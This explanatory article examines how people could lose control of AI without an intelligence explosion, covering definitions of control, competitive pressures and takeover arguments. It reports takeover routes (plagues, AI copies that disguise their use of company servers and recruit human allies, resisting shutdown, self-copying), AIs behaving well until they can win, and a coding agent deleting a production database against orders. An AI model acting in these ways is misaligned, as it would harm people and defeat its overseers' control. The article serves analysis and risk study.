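# Losing control of AI without superintelligence or recursive self-improvement

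## What does it mean to lose control of AI that is not superintelligent?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control is a state in which people can no longer set goals for a system or process and reliably achieve them. In many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, this happens after engineers build a system that is as good at AI research as they are. That system designs a better one, and the process repeats until, soon, a system outthinks people at everything. A more modest worry is that people might lose control of systems no more intelligent than those they already use, by giving them decisions that nobody can check in time or targets that differ from what anybody wants. Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition, and researchers have offered several that conflict.

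### The intelligence explosion and its parts

The story goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers retells the argument as a succession of generations of machines, each of which creates a more intelligent one.

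Writers now use separate terms for three related ideas. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, which is roughly the machine Good described. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI ability that this process produces.

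Recursive self-improvement, an intelligence explosion and superintelligence don't have to occur together. AI systems can help build their successors, as they already do to some extent, while shortages of data or energy keep progress gradual. Human researchers might reach superintelligence through ordinary work, without any machine designing the next one. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman at chess without being superintelligent. Doubting an intelligence explosion therefore doesn't show that AI will stay below human level, and doubting either an explosion or superintelligence doesn't settle whether people will keep control of the AI they have.

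### Two meanings of "narrow"

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as AI that does one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. General-purpose AI, by contrast, can do many kinds of task. Artificial general intelligence, which the report treats as hypothetical, would equal or surpass people at all or almost all cognitive tasks.

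"Narrow" can describe either what a model is able to do or the job it has been given. A model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is the model plus whatever developers build around it, such as an interface, filters and connections to other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with web access and other features. A parcel company can restrict a general model like this to answering questions about parcels. The model could also write a sonnet or repair a computer program, but its job is narrow. Many trading and targeting systems now contain general models in the same way.

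Below, a narrow system is an AI system whose task and permissions stay within one domain, even if the model inside it is general. Permissions are the actions the system is authorized to take, such as placing an order or running code. People set these limits and can change them without any advance in AI. For example, if someone at the parcel company allows the chatbot to issue refunds, the same model can now spend money. A narrow system can also have large effects, since one that does a single job in a power grid or a stock exchange affects everyone who depends on that grid or exchange.

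### Control as setting goals and reaching them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. Under this definition, a person who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner wasn't in control of winning, because luck is not reliable.

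A person, a firm, a government or a looser group such as a research community may set the goals. Their "system" is anything they use to reach those goals, including thermostats, truck fleets and ministries. Being in control of the system has four requirements.

People must be able to set goals and change them. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who hits heavy traffic on the way to the airport. The tourist can save the holiday by booking a later flight, but a tourist who cannot give up the original flight will miss it and lose the holiday too.

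They also need a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The loop can break at any step. A driver may fail to see a child in the road, see the child but be too drunk to react, or brake and find that the brakes have failed.

A working loop is little use without enough capacity to deal with the conditions it meets. This is the "law of requisite variety", which Chin and colleagues take from W. Ross Ashby's 1956 work on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Capacity includes speed and frequency as well as strength. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks capacity, but so does a powerful heater if its owner never lets it run at full power or its thermostat measures the room too rarely.

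Finally, the parts of the system must pursue sub-goals that serve the main goal. For example, a delivery company may pay its drivers a bonus for each parcel they scan at the right address. A driver could earn the bonus by scanning a parcel there and then keeping it, even though the bonus is meant to get parcels delivered.

Control is therefore relative to a particular goal. Chin and colleagues write it as a function f(g, s) that takes a goal g and a system s and returns yes or no. A firm is in control of g if it has some system s for which the answer is yes, so it can be in control of its deliveries but not its costs. A yes means only that the firm has a good chance of achieving the goal, since success is never certain.

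People can be in control in this sense without directly controlling an AI system, as long as they still get what they set out to get. They can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court, the judges can no longer do their work reliably, even though no AI has taken over the court. Chin and colleagues conclude that individuals and groups can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

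That conclusion is true partly because of how loss of control is defined. Under this definition, a broken thermostat also counts, as the paper acknowledges. It is therefore easy to show that control can fail without superintelligence, but harder to establish how much control people could lose and whether they could get it back.

### The software that orders every second

Suppose a supermarket chain lets software order its stock. Every second, the software checks sales and inventory and decides what to buy. A manager reads a report each morning, so the software makes 86,400 decisions between reports.

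The manager wants full shelves, little waste and spending within budget. These goals are attainable, and the manager can change them when circumstances change. But suppose only an outside contractor can change the software's settings, which takes two weeks. If a heatwave arrives and the chain needs more water and less soup, the manager can still choose a new goal but can't make the system pursue it in time.

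The software runs a control loop once a second. The manager is supposed to supervise it through an outer loop, which runs once a day and uses only the information in the report. If the report lists spending and empty shelves but leaves out the food that staff throw away, the manager can read every page and miss the problem, even if the same report comes more often.

The difference in speed between the software and the manager limits the manager's capacity to control it. Suppose a misplaced decimal point in a supplier's price list makes goods look ten times cheaper than they are, and the software starts to overbuy, wasting one euro a second. If this begins just after the morning report, the chain can lose €86,400 before the manager sees the first sign in the next day's report. An hourly report would cut the worst case to €3,600 plus whatever is lost while the manager reacts. An automatic stop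 after €1,000 of unusual spending would reduce the loss further without requiring anyone to read faster.

So the manager does not have to keep pace with the software. The delivery company in Chin and colleagues' examples does not steer each truck, just as a shepherd does not direct each sheep. The chain needs to check and correct the software often enough to limit the damage that can build up between checks. In a trade where prices change once a month and the software can spend very little, a daily report may be enough.

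The sub-goals can be wrong even when nothing malfunctions. Say the chain has told the software to minimise empty shelves, which is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. The software keeps the shelves full by ordering far too much fresh fish, and much of it is thrown away. The software has misaligned interests only in the sense that its behaviour promotes something other than what the chain wants, which doesn't imply consciousness or intent. The automatic stop may never trigger, because large fish orders have become usual.

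### Definitions that start from the AI

Most other definitions depend on whether people can still restrain a particular AI system. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI comes to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By this standard, the supermarket has not lost control of its software, since anyone with the password can switch it off.

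Bengio and colleagues also concentrate on what they call active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people in charge. The relevant abilities they list include deception, evading monitoring and copying itself to other computers. The ordering software needs none of these to ruin its owner. They treat separately a passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer exercise control. This is much closer to what Chin and colleagues have in mind.

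The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold, under which people lose control of a model when they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that, by this definition, loss of control has arguably already happened. They cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. That case would not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people had no difficulty regaining control.

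*The Missing Boundary* (2026) defines loss of control at the level of single actions. An agent, meaning an AI system that acts with little or no human oversight, exhibits loss of control if it takes an action that its operator has not authorised, the action visibly changes the environment, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Considering a forbidden action, or trying one and being blocked, does not count. An auditor can apply this rule from records, without guessing what went on inside the model. But because the rule depends on authorisation and not on harm, it can give strange results. If the supermarket chain has authorised the software to buy fish, every order is within bounds, even if the orders bankrupt the chain. Creating one harmless file without permission, however, counts as loss of control.

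The rule about single actions suits a developer testing a new agent, while a government planning for an emergency has good reason to care most about AI that nobody can stop. Neither test helps much in judging whether people can lose out through systems that stay inside their permissions, so that question needs the wider idea of control. Stix and colleagues warn that, without a clear and actionable definition, people may raise false alarms about events that fall short of loss of control. The wider idea is clear enough, but it covers minor faults as well as disasters, so anyone who uses it has to say each time how serious the loss is and how long it lasts.

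### Short, lasting and irreversible losses

A short failure is one that people can repair with the means they already have. The supermarket's manager reads the report, stops the software, corrects the price list and has control again by lunchtime.

In a lasting loss, people can regain control, but doing so is slow or expensive. Suppose that the chain dismissed its human buyers years ago and that suppliers now accept orders only from software. The manager has the password to switch the software off, but doing so would empty the shelves within days. The chain could hire and train new buyers, but until it does, it depends on a system that it cannot properly direct.

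A loss of control is irreversible when control cannot be regained. For the chain, that might mean bankruptcy. Its customers would shop somewhere else the next morning, which is why Chin and colleagues insist on asking who has lost control, and at what level. They illustrate levels with the *Titanic*. If the iceberg had opened four watertight compartments, the crew would have lost only those compartments, but it opened five and they lost the ship. A loss can also change category as it spreads. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 only temporarily, but the aircraft never recovered.

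Stix and colleagues offer a more formal scale based on severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From 130 works they drew 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough to price. They call an event a "deviation" if it costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain, but only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in the four of the 12 scenarios that end in human extinction.

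The scale is useful for severity but weak on duration, because Stix and colleagues could not measure persistence separately and used the same dollar estimate for both axes. Their graph therefore ranks an expensive accident that people undo the same day as more persistent than a dependence that costs little but that nobody can undo. They also leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain, including the slow, cumulative loss of influence that other authors call gradual disempowerment. What they call a "deviation" may therefore be a lasting loss, as it would be for the supermarket.

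How long people go without control also doesn't determine how long the harm lasts. The chain can cancel a mistaken order for fish. An army that loses control of a weapon for one minute may fully regain control, but it can't reverse any deaths the weapon caused. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) counts several million deaths as a catastrophe and reserves "existential" for threats to humanity's whole long-term potential. A short failure in the wrong place could kill several million people.

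## Why might AI be dangerous without an intelligence explosion?

The best-known argument that people could permanently lose control of AI depends on an intelligence explosion. It has four steps:

1. People build an AI that is better at designing AI than human researchers are.
2. An intelligence explosion follows and produces a superintelligence.
3. The superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power over all rivals to impose its aims on them.
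4. Its aims are not what people want, and it uses its power to pursue them anyway.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the usual source for the argument, defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to allow "complete world domination". *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes a summary in which a single project builds a single AI, which goes through an intelligence explosion by itself and ends up dominant.

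Sceptics tend to dispute step 2, arguing, for example, that each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so that the process eventually stops. Several writers have replied that step 3 could be reached without an explosion, though they disagree about how.

### General AI without a self-improving machine

In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, machine-learning researcher Krakovna (2015) considers AI that is improved by people rather than by itself. She thought an intelligence explosion was relatively likely, but objected when sceptics dismissed it as science fiction and concluded that there was little to worry about. She lists six dangers that would remain even if an explosion were impossible.

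One reason is that researchers, companies and governments all gain from building more powerful AI quickly. Krakovna therefore expects them to continue until they hit physical limits, which probably lie above human intelligence in many respects. AI could then overtake people even if no AI system ever designs its successor.

The other five dangers are reasons why people might struggle to control general AI once they had it. A sufficiently advanced system would by default pursue what researchers call convergent instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any other goal. Extra computers usually help with a task, and the system can't finish the task if it is switched off, so it would tend to gather resources and keep itself running. Krakovna compares this to the way people destroy animal habitats for natural resources.

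A system can also follow its instructions and still produce a result that nobody wanted. Researchers once used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs through repeated variation and selection, to design a circuit that produces a regular signal (an oscillator). The algorithm instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. Krakovna expects worse surprises from AI that is more powerful and harder to understand.

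It is also hard to write down everything that people care about. If someone tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible and gives no value to speed limits or pedestrians, nothing in its goal would stop it from speeding or hitting people. Even a system that understood human values perfectly might not adopt them. People understand that evolution "designed" them to reproduce, but they still eat sugar for the taste. Finally, a general AI with internet access could hack thousands of computers and copy itself onto them. Keeping it offline would be inconvenient, and Krakovna suspects many researchers would skip the precaution.

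All six points are about general AI, so they don't automatically apply to narrow systems. A program that sets hotel prices could fail like the car if its makers left something important out of its target. But it can't copy itself across the internet, and if nothing in it represents being switched off, it can't plan to prevent it. A general model with a narrow job is harder to judge because it may have some of the abilities that worry Krakovna. If it does, the risk depends a lot on how well its permissions limit what it can do.

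### Could an AI gain power before it could build a better AI?

In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, Mennen (2017) takes up Krakovna's point and asks which of two thresholds an AI would reach first.

An intelligence explosion starts when an AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at creating AI and has some motive to do it. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, an AI must be sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to its ends, which is a different skill. If AI becomes good enough at AI research first, it goes on to become superintelligent and gains the strategic advantage soon after. But if it first becomes good enough at shaping the world, it can take over without having built a better AI.

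Mennen argued only that it is plausible for AI to become able to take over the world before it becomes good at programming AI. Some tasks are much harder for AI, relative to people, than others. AI systems in 2017 were poor at programming AI, so that might have been one of the last things they learned. Taking over the world might also be unusually hard for them, but Mennen saw no strong reason to be confident that it was harder than programming AI. An AI only modestly more capable than people might spot a weakness that no human would think of, or excel at some other kind of engineering and build machines that outcompete us.

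An AI that could build a better successor might also decline to do so if it couldn't be sure that the successor would share its preferences. It would face its own version of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

The claim about programming is weaker now that AI systems do much of the programming at the laboratories that build them, which makes them more likely to reach the research threshold first. The two thresholds were also unequal from the start, because an AI has to outdo only one profession to set off an intelligence explosion but all of humanity to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could gain that advantage first only if there were a shortcut to it. This does not affect the point about successors, which concerns an AI that is already good enough at AI research.

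Mennen concedes that an AI that had not been through an intelligence explosion would have a less decisive advantage over people, so an attempt to take over would be more likely to fail. Containment, which Mennen considers close to hopeless against a superintelligence, might work. Alignment would probably be easier too, partly because people would be more likely to notice and correct problems, and partly because a weaker system is less able to exploit differences between the goals people gave it and the goals they meant. Mennen suggests trying to ensure that the first AI capable of taking over has not been through an explosion.

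The original essay didn't describe what a world without an intelligence explosion would look like. A reader commented that developers would probably sell many AIs of roughly human ability, for different purposes, all over the world. Mennen called this omission an important oversight and added that several AIs might gain decisive advantages over humans without gaining them over each other. That stretches the term "decisive advantage", since each AI would still have rivals, but people might find it just as hard to regain control from several AIs as from one.

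### One dangerous skill

Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that a "hard takeoff", a rapid jump to superhuman intelligence, would be enough to give an AI a decisive strategic advantage but isn't necessary. The AI needs only an ability to attack in some area that exceeds humanity's ability to defend itself there. If the two are close to begin with, a small edge could be decisive, and arguments about how far intelligence can rise above the human level may be irrelevant.

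Sotala's example is an AI that can defeat our defences against biological weapons and is passable at logistics and production. It releases plagues that devastate society, then builds its own infrastructure with drone factories it bought legally. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observes that defenders have to succeed every time and attackers only once. But in the passage Sotala quotes, Schneier also says that society mostly wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it, and he asks whether that will remain true as technology advances.

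The AI would also have to keep itself running after a takeover. If its electricity comes from power stations with human staff, a plague that kills the staff will shut it down too. Sotala accepts that an attacker would need the means to rebuild, unless it was facing destruction anyway. In a comment on the post, Vadim Kosoy replied that this obstacle will shrink as people automate their infrastructure, because an AI could then run the infrastructure without them and would have more weak points to attack. So how capable an AI must be to take over depends partly on what people have already automated.

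Sotala (2018) argues in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an otherwise "dumb" general AI would be as worrying as a superintelligence if it had the "crucial capabilities" needed to take over the world. Superintelligence worries people because they assume that it has those capabilities. Sotala mainly discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but adds that enormous harm may not require superhuman abilities, since anyone authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

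Sotala also reduces the power required in step 3 to a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten catastrophe but not to rule the world. He defines catastrophe as serious worldwide damage and at least ten million deaths. An AI with this much power might attack if it had rivals. Suppose two AIs could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the greater the risk that the other acts first, so either might act early despite poor odds. A failed attempt could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave the surviving humans in charge. Humanity's loss of control would then be temporary, although the turmoil could make the next crisis harder to handle.

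Each of these stories requires several things to go wrong together, which makes any one of them unlikely. Sotala acknowledges this but answers that there are many routes to disaster, and only one has to lead there. If ten routes were independent and each had a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. The routes are not independent, however, because most of them require an AI that has aims conflicting with ours and is willing to act on them. If no such AI ever exists, most of the routes are ruled out.

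### Strength in numbers

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, does without superhuman skill and relies on numbers. Suppose that a company trains an AI that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ of them per second. The computation that went into training could therefore run the model for

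10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is the same as 300 million copies working for one year, equal to about 6% of the roughly five billion people of working age.

The copies could earn money to rent more computers. They could also look for ways to use the computers more efficiently, which would allow still more copies. This feedback loop is similar to part of an intelligence explosion, but it increases the number of AIs instead of their intelligence, and the first 300 million copies do not depend on it.

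The figures are rough. Karnofsky adapted them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but assumed that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in that report's central estimate. If he had changed only that assumption to match the report, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes, however, that using the report's central assumptions throughout would raise the number above 300 million. A more serious problem is that a headcount ignores physical limits. A company that can copy a remote worker in moments still has to build mines and power stations, so 300 million AIs might spend much of their time waiting for physical work to be finished.

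Karnofsky thinks that a large population of AIs would find ways to keep running even if people tried to unplug their servers. They could recruit human allies to rent property and computers for them, or use a company's servers for something else while making them appear to be doing the company's work. If people deliberately ran very few AIs, a single one that hacked into enough servers could start copying itself, with few other AIs competing for the space.

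Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the AIs would work together against people and leaves the reasons for other essays. His argument therefore supports step 3, that AI could overpower us, but leaves step 4 open. It also does not apply to narrow systems, because it assumes that each copy has a skilled human worker's range of abilities.

### AI as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI doesn't have to be an agent with large ambitions. He accepts that AI could speed up AI research, perhaps explosively, but expects the improvement to come from many separate tools. One might search for better model designs while another designs chips, much as research groups divide up the work today. No system would have to rewrite itself, and the products would mostly be services that perform bounded tasks.

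Drexler uses translation as his model case. An excellent translator might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human psychology, but its task ends when the text is finished. Seizing computers or resisting shutdown would waste resources without improving the translation, so developers who select for speed and low cost would tend to eliminate such behavior. Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, to show that a very intelligent AI need not be kind. Drexler points out that, by the same principle, a very intelligent AI can have a small goal that it soon completes.

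Drexler also disputes how an AI could become powerful enough to take over. In Bostrom's terms, an AI has a strategic "superpower" only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI could be extremely good at hacking and still lack that lead if everyone else has strong AI services too. This is a reasonable answer to Karnofsky, because his 300 million AI copies would be less of a threat if other people had AIs that reliably worked for them. It is weaker against Sotala, because equal abilities still favour the attacker where attack is much easier than defence. Drexler would give defenders far greater resources and have them rehearse attacks before a dangerous AI appears, which could work, but only if people prepare in time.

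Drexler acknowledges other weaknesses. Services that can build almost anything can also build dangerous agents, and he thinks people probably will build general agents unless someone prevents it. Several services working together might also begin to act like an agent even though none was built as one. And since 2019, single general models have taken on many of the tasks Drexler expected separate tools to do. The idea of bounded tasks still makes sense for such models, but the boundary now depends more on the job and permissions people give them than on their abilities.

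Drexler also predicts which decisions people will hand over to AI. In missile guidance and high-frequency trading, a slow decision can mean a loss, so competition favours giving AI direct control. Drexler argues that quality matters more than speed in strategy, and that an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options for a person to choose from. Senior leaders would therefore have little reason to give up their authority.

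People might still lose control, as in one of Sotala's scenarios, where a company has an AI that officially only gives advice. The advice has never been wrong, so no manager wants to risk their job by going against it. Drexler is right that the managers keep their authority, but they may have stopped using it. This does little harm as long as the advice serves the company's goals, and the company may even have more control than before. It becomes dangerous if the advice starts to serve other goals and nobody can tell anymore.

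### Would slower progress leave time to respond?

Krakovna doubts that people would have time to notice and fix each problem with AI, even without an intelligence explosion. If AI reached or passed human level over months or even years, universities and governments might not keep up. People are also bad at coordinating. Even if most of them agreed to slow down, malicious groups or over-eager researchers could continue. Krakovna quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

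Suppose a regulator needs three years to agree on a rule, while the number of decisions AI makes in an industry doubles every year. By the time the rule takes effect, AI is making eight times as many decisions as when the regulator started. A limit on how much any one system can spend might still work, but a rule that requires a person to review every decision would need eight times as many reviewers.

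Krakovna's reply shows that extra time might not be enough, but the time could still be useful. Drexler argues that small failures usually come before large ones, just as small aircraft crashed before large aircraft did, so developers should have plenty of lesser mishaps to learn from. Karnofsky is less hopeful about AIs that are secretly working against people. He thinks there might be a few warning signs, but most of these AIs would behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as sides in a civil war may live in peace until shortly before the fighting.

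Some losses of control also cause no accidents to learn from. If a company hands one more decision to an AI and profits rise, nobody investigates. The company may not discover how much control it has given up until it tries to take the decision back.

Kokotajlo argued by analogy with historical cases that slow progress could still end with one project in command, but later withdrew the argument after finding a big mistake in it. Mennen's expectation that slower progress would leave several AIs with power seems the safer assumption.

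### Seizing power and losing control

Most of these arguments are about capable agents that seize power. To do that, an AI must have aims that conflict with ours and be able to pursue them against people trying to stop it. Sotala and Karnofsky argue that this could take less ability than superintelligence. Neither shows that an AI would try, and the case that it would still rests mainly on reasoning like Krakovna's about instrumental goals, which applies to advanced general systems.

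People could also lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Sotala describes a "gradual takeover" in which companies, governments and individuals hand functions to AI until they depend on it. The systems are narrow at first, but upgrades make some of them general, and over time they end up making all the decisions. People know this is risky, but the systems are profitable and too much now depends on them.

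Sotala's story ends with general AI in charge, but part of it could happen even if the upgrades stopped early and every system stuck to its task. If competition has pushed people into relying on decisions they can't check, taking those decisions back may cost more than any one of them can afford. The supermarket chain is in this position once it has dismissed its buyers, even though the ordering software has no goal of keeping it there. Whether many such losses of control could add up to a permanent one is a separate question.

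The two kinds of loss can also happen in sequence. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala notes that an AI that had gradually gained a lot of power might later find a way to become far more powerful. By then, it would have less power left to seize.

The two claims need different evidence. If AI systems deceive their developers or resist being switched off, that supports the claim about seizure, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a bank could still trade without its software. That depends on how quickly the software acts, who can check it, and what it would cost to do the work another way. If Drexler is right that AI will consist mostly of bounded services, only the claim about seizure becomes much less likely, because in his account people still hand over direct control in markets and in war.

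## Why would people keep improving AI systems and handing them decisions?

Companies have separate incentives to make AI systems more capable and to give them more authority. A supermarket chain might pay for software that forecasts sales more accurately, which adds capability, or let its software send orders to suppliers without a buyer's approval, which adds authority. The chain can do either without the other, and either can reduce its control.

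Suppose the buyers still approve every order, but the new software is right 99 times out of 100 and uses far more data than they can read. They will catch few of the remaining mistakes, and after months of approving everything they may stop looking. The chain's review is then weaker, even though nobody's permissions have changed. Giving the software more authority has a quicker effect. If the chain keeps last year's software but stops requiring approval for its orders, the same mistakes reach suppliers before anyone sees them.

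A manager can understand all of this and go ahead anyway, because the company saves money on staff every month and a bad failure might never happen. If one does, part of the harm may fall on customers or suppliers. And if a rival has already cut its costs this way, refusing to follow may look riskier.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two competing firms must each decide whether to have a person review their AI's decisions. Review is slow and costs money, so a firm that drops it can undercut one that keeps it. The numbers below are each firm's profit minus its expected losses from accidents, with Firm A's first.

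| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A earns 3 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it. If B drops review, A earns 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A therefore earns one unit more by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms have already counted the risk of accidents in these payoffs, so warning them about it would change nothing.

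A penalty could lead both firms to keep review. Suppose a firm that drops review loses an amount p through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. If its rival keeps review, the firm earns 4 − p by dropping review and 3 by keeping it. If its rival drops review, the firm earns 2 − p by dropping review and 1 by keeping it. When p is above 1, keeping review is better in both cases, so both firms keep it and earn 3. With a penalty of 0.5, both firms still drop review and each earns 1.5. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to be above 10 for the expected penalty to be above 1.

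The penalty also has to apply to both firms. If only A faces a penalty of 1.5, A keeps review and earns 1, while B drops review and earns 4. A government that regulates its own companies but not their foreign competitors could produce this result.

Firms that compete year after year might keep review without a penalty for dropping it. Suppose each firm keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that drops review first gains 1 that year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). It does at least as well by keeping review if it values each year's profit at least half as much as the previous year's. But this only works if each firm can see whether the other still reviews, which is hard because a reviewer who approves everything unread looks the same from outside as a careful one.

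This argument assumes that firms earn more by dropping review. If reviewers catch enough expensive mistakes, or customers will pay more for checked work, a firm that keeps review earns more and there is no dilemma.

### A race to build the first AI

The two-firm game is about handing decisions to AI, while *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure to make AI more capable. In this model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

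Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, differences in capability matter much more than anything a team can gain by reducing safety.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

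Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team would also cause a disaster slightly more often in the cases where it was going to win anyway, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

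se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a precaution level of s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If the two teams halved their enmity, they would take full precautions and the risk would fall to zero.

More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. These are the risks of disaster that the model gives for μ = 2 and e = 1:

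| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' have neither reason to cut them. One exception to the general pattern is that when enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Another is that extra teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. With μ = 4 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

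Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives all teams the same enmity towards each other, treats a capability as either known exactly or not at all, and goes straight to the outcome without following the race over time. The model also has no customers, regulators or courts. Teams can't invest to become more capable, and precautions never make an AI work better. The most important simplification is that the race ends when one team wins. A company that sells pricing software keeps competing after each release, and if it sells a bad version, it can lose customers and fix the next one. The model gives a reason why careful teams might cut precautions, but its percentages are not forecasts.

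### From advice to action

One way to limit an AI's authority is to have it only give advice. Karnofsky once proposed this, using the example of Google Maps, which ranks the routes and displays the best one but leaves the decision to the driver. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that such "tool AIs" will lose out to "agent AIs", which act on their own conclusions.

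Branwen argues on economic grounds that the person becomes the bottleneck as software improves. Suppose software takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If engineers cut the software's part to one minute, removing the person saves half. Once the software needs only one second, a firm without a reviewer decides 61 times as fast as a firm with one. Each gain in capability therefore strengthens the case for letting the software decide alone, even if the reviewer's work is as good as before. Armed forces face similar pressure when an opponent's weapons react faster than people can.

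The reviewer may also stop adding anything. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now mainly prepare the openings. But everyone agrees on what counts as winning in chess. A loan officer who is worse than software at predicting who will repay may still be the only one to notice that the bank has given the software the wrong target.

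Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns more efficiently if it can choose what to learn from. For example, researchers running a medical trial will learn more from the same number of patients if they can shift their effort towards the treatments that are hardest to assess, rather than following a fixed plan. An agent can also decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided that it has learned when acting doesn't help. This is a good reason to give systems more freedom while they learn, but an AI can choose its own training examples without having authority over the outside world, such as access to a bank account.

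An AI adviser might even recommend that its owner let it act directly. The short post *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking an AI for the best plan that uses its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The post presents this as a somewhat weaker argument. The owner can always refuse, but refusing gets harder if all the earlier advice was good.

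Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. There are also many options between software that only gives advice and software that acts freely. The supermarket chain could remove most of the delay by letting its software place orders of up to €1,000 and having a person approve larger ones.

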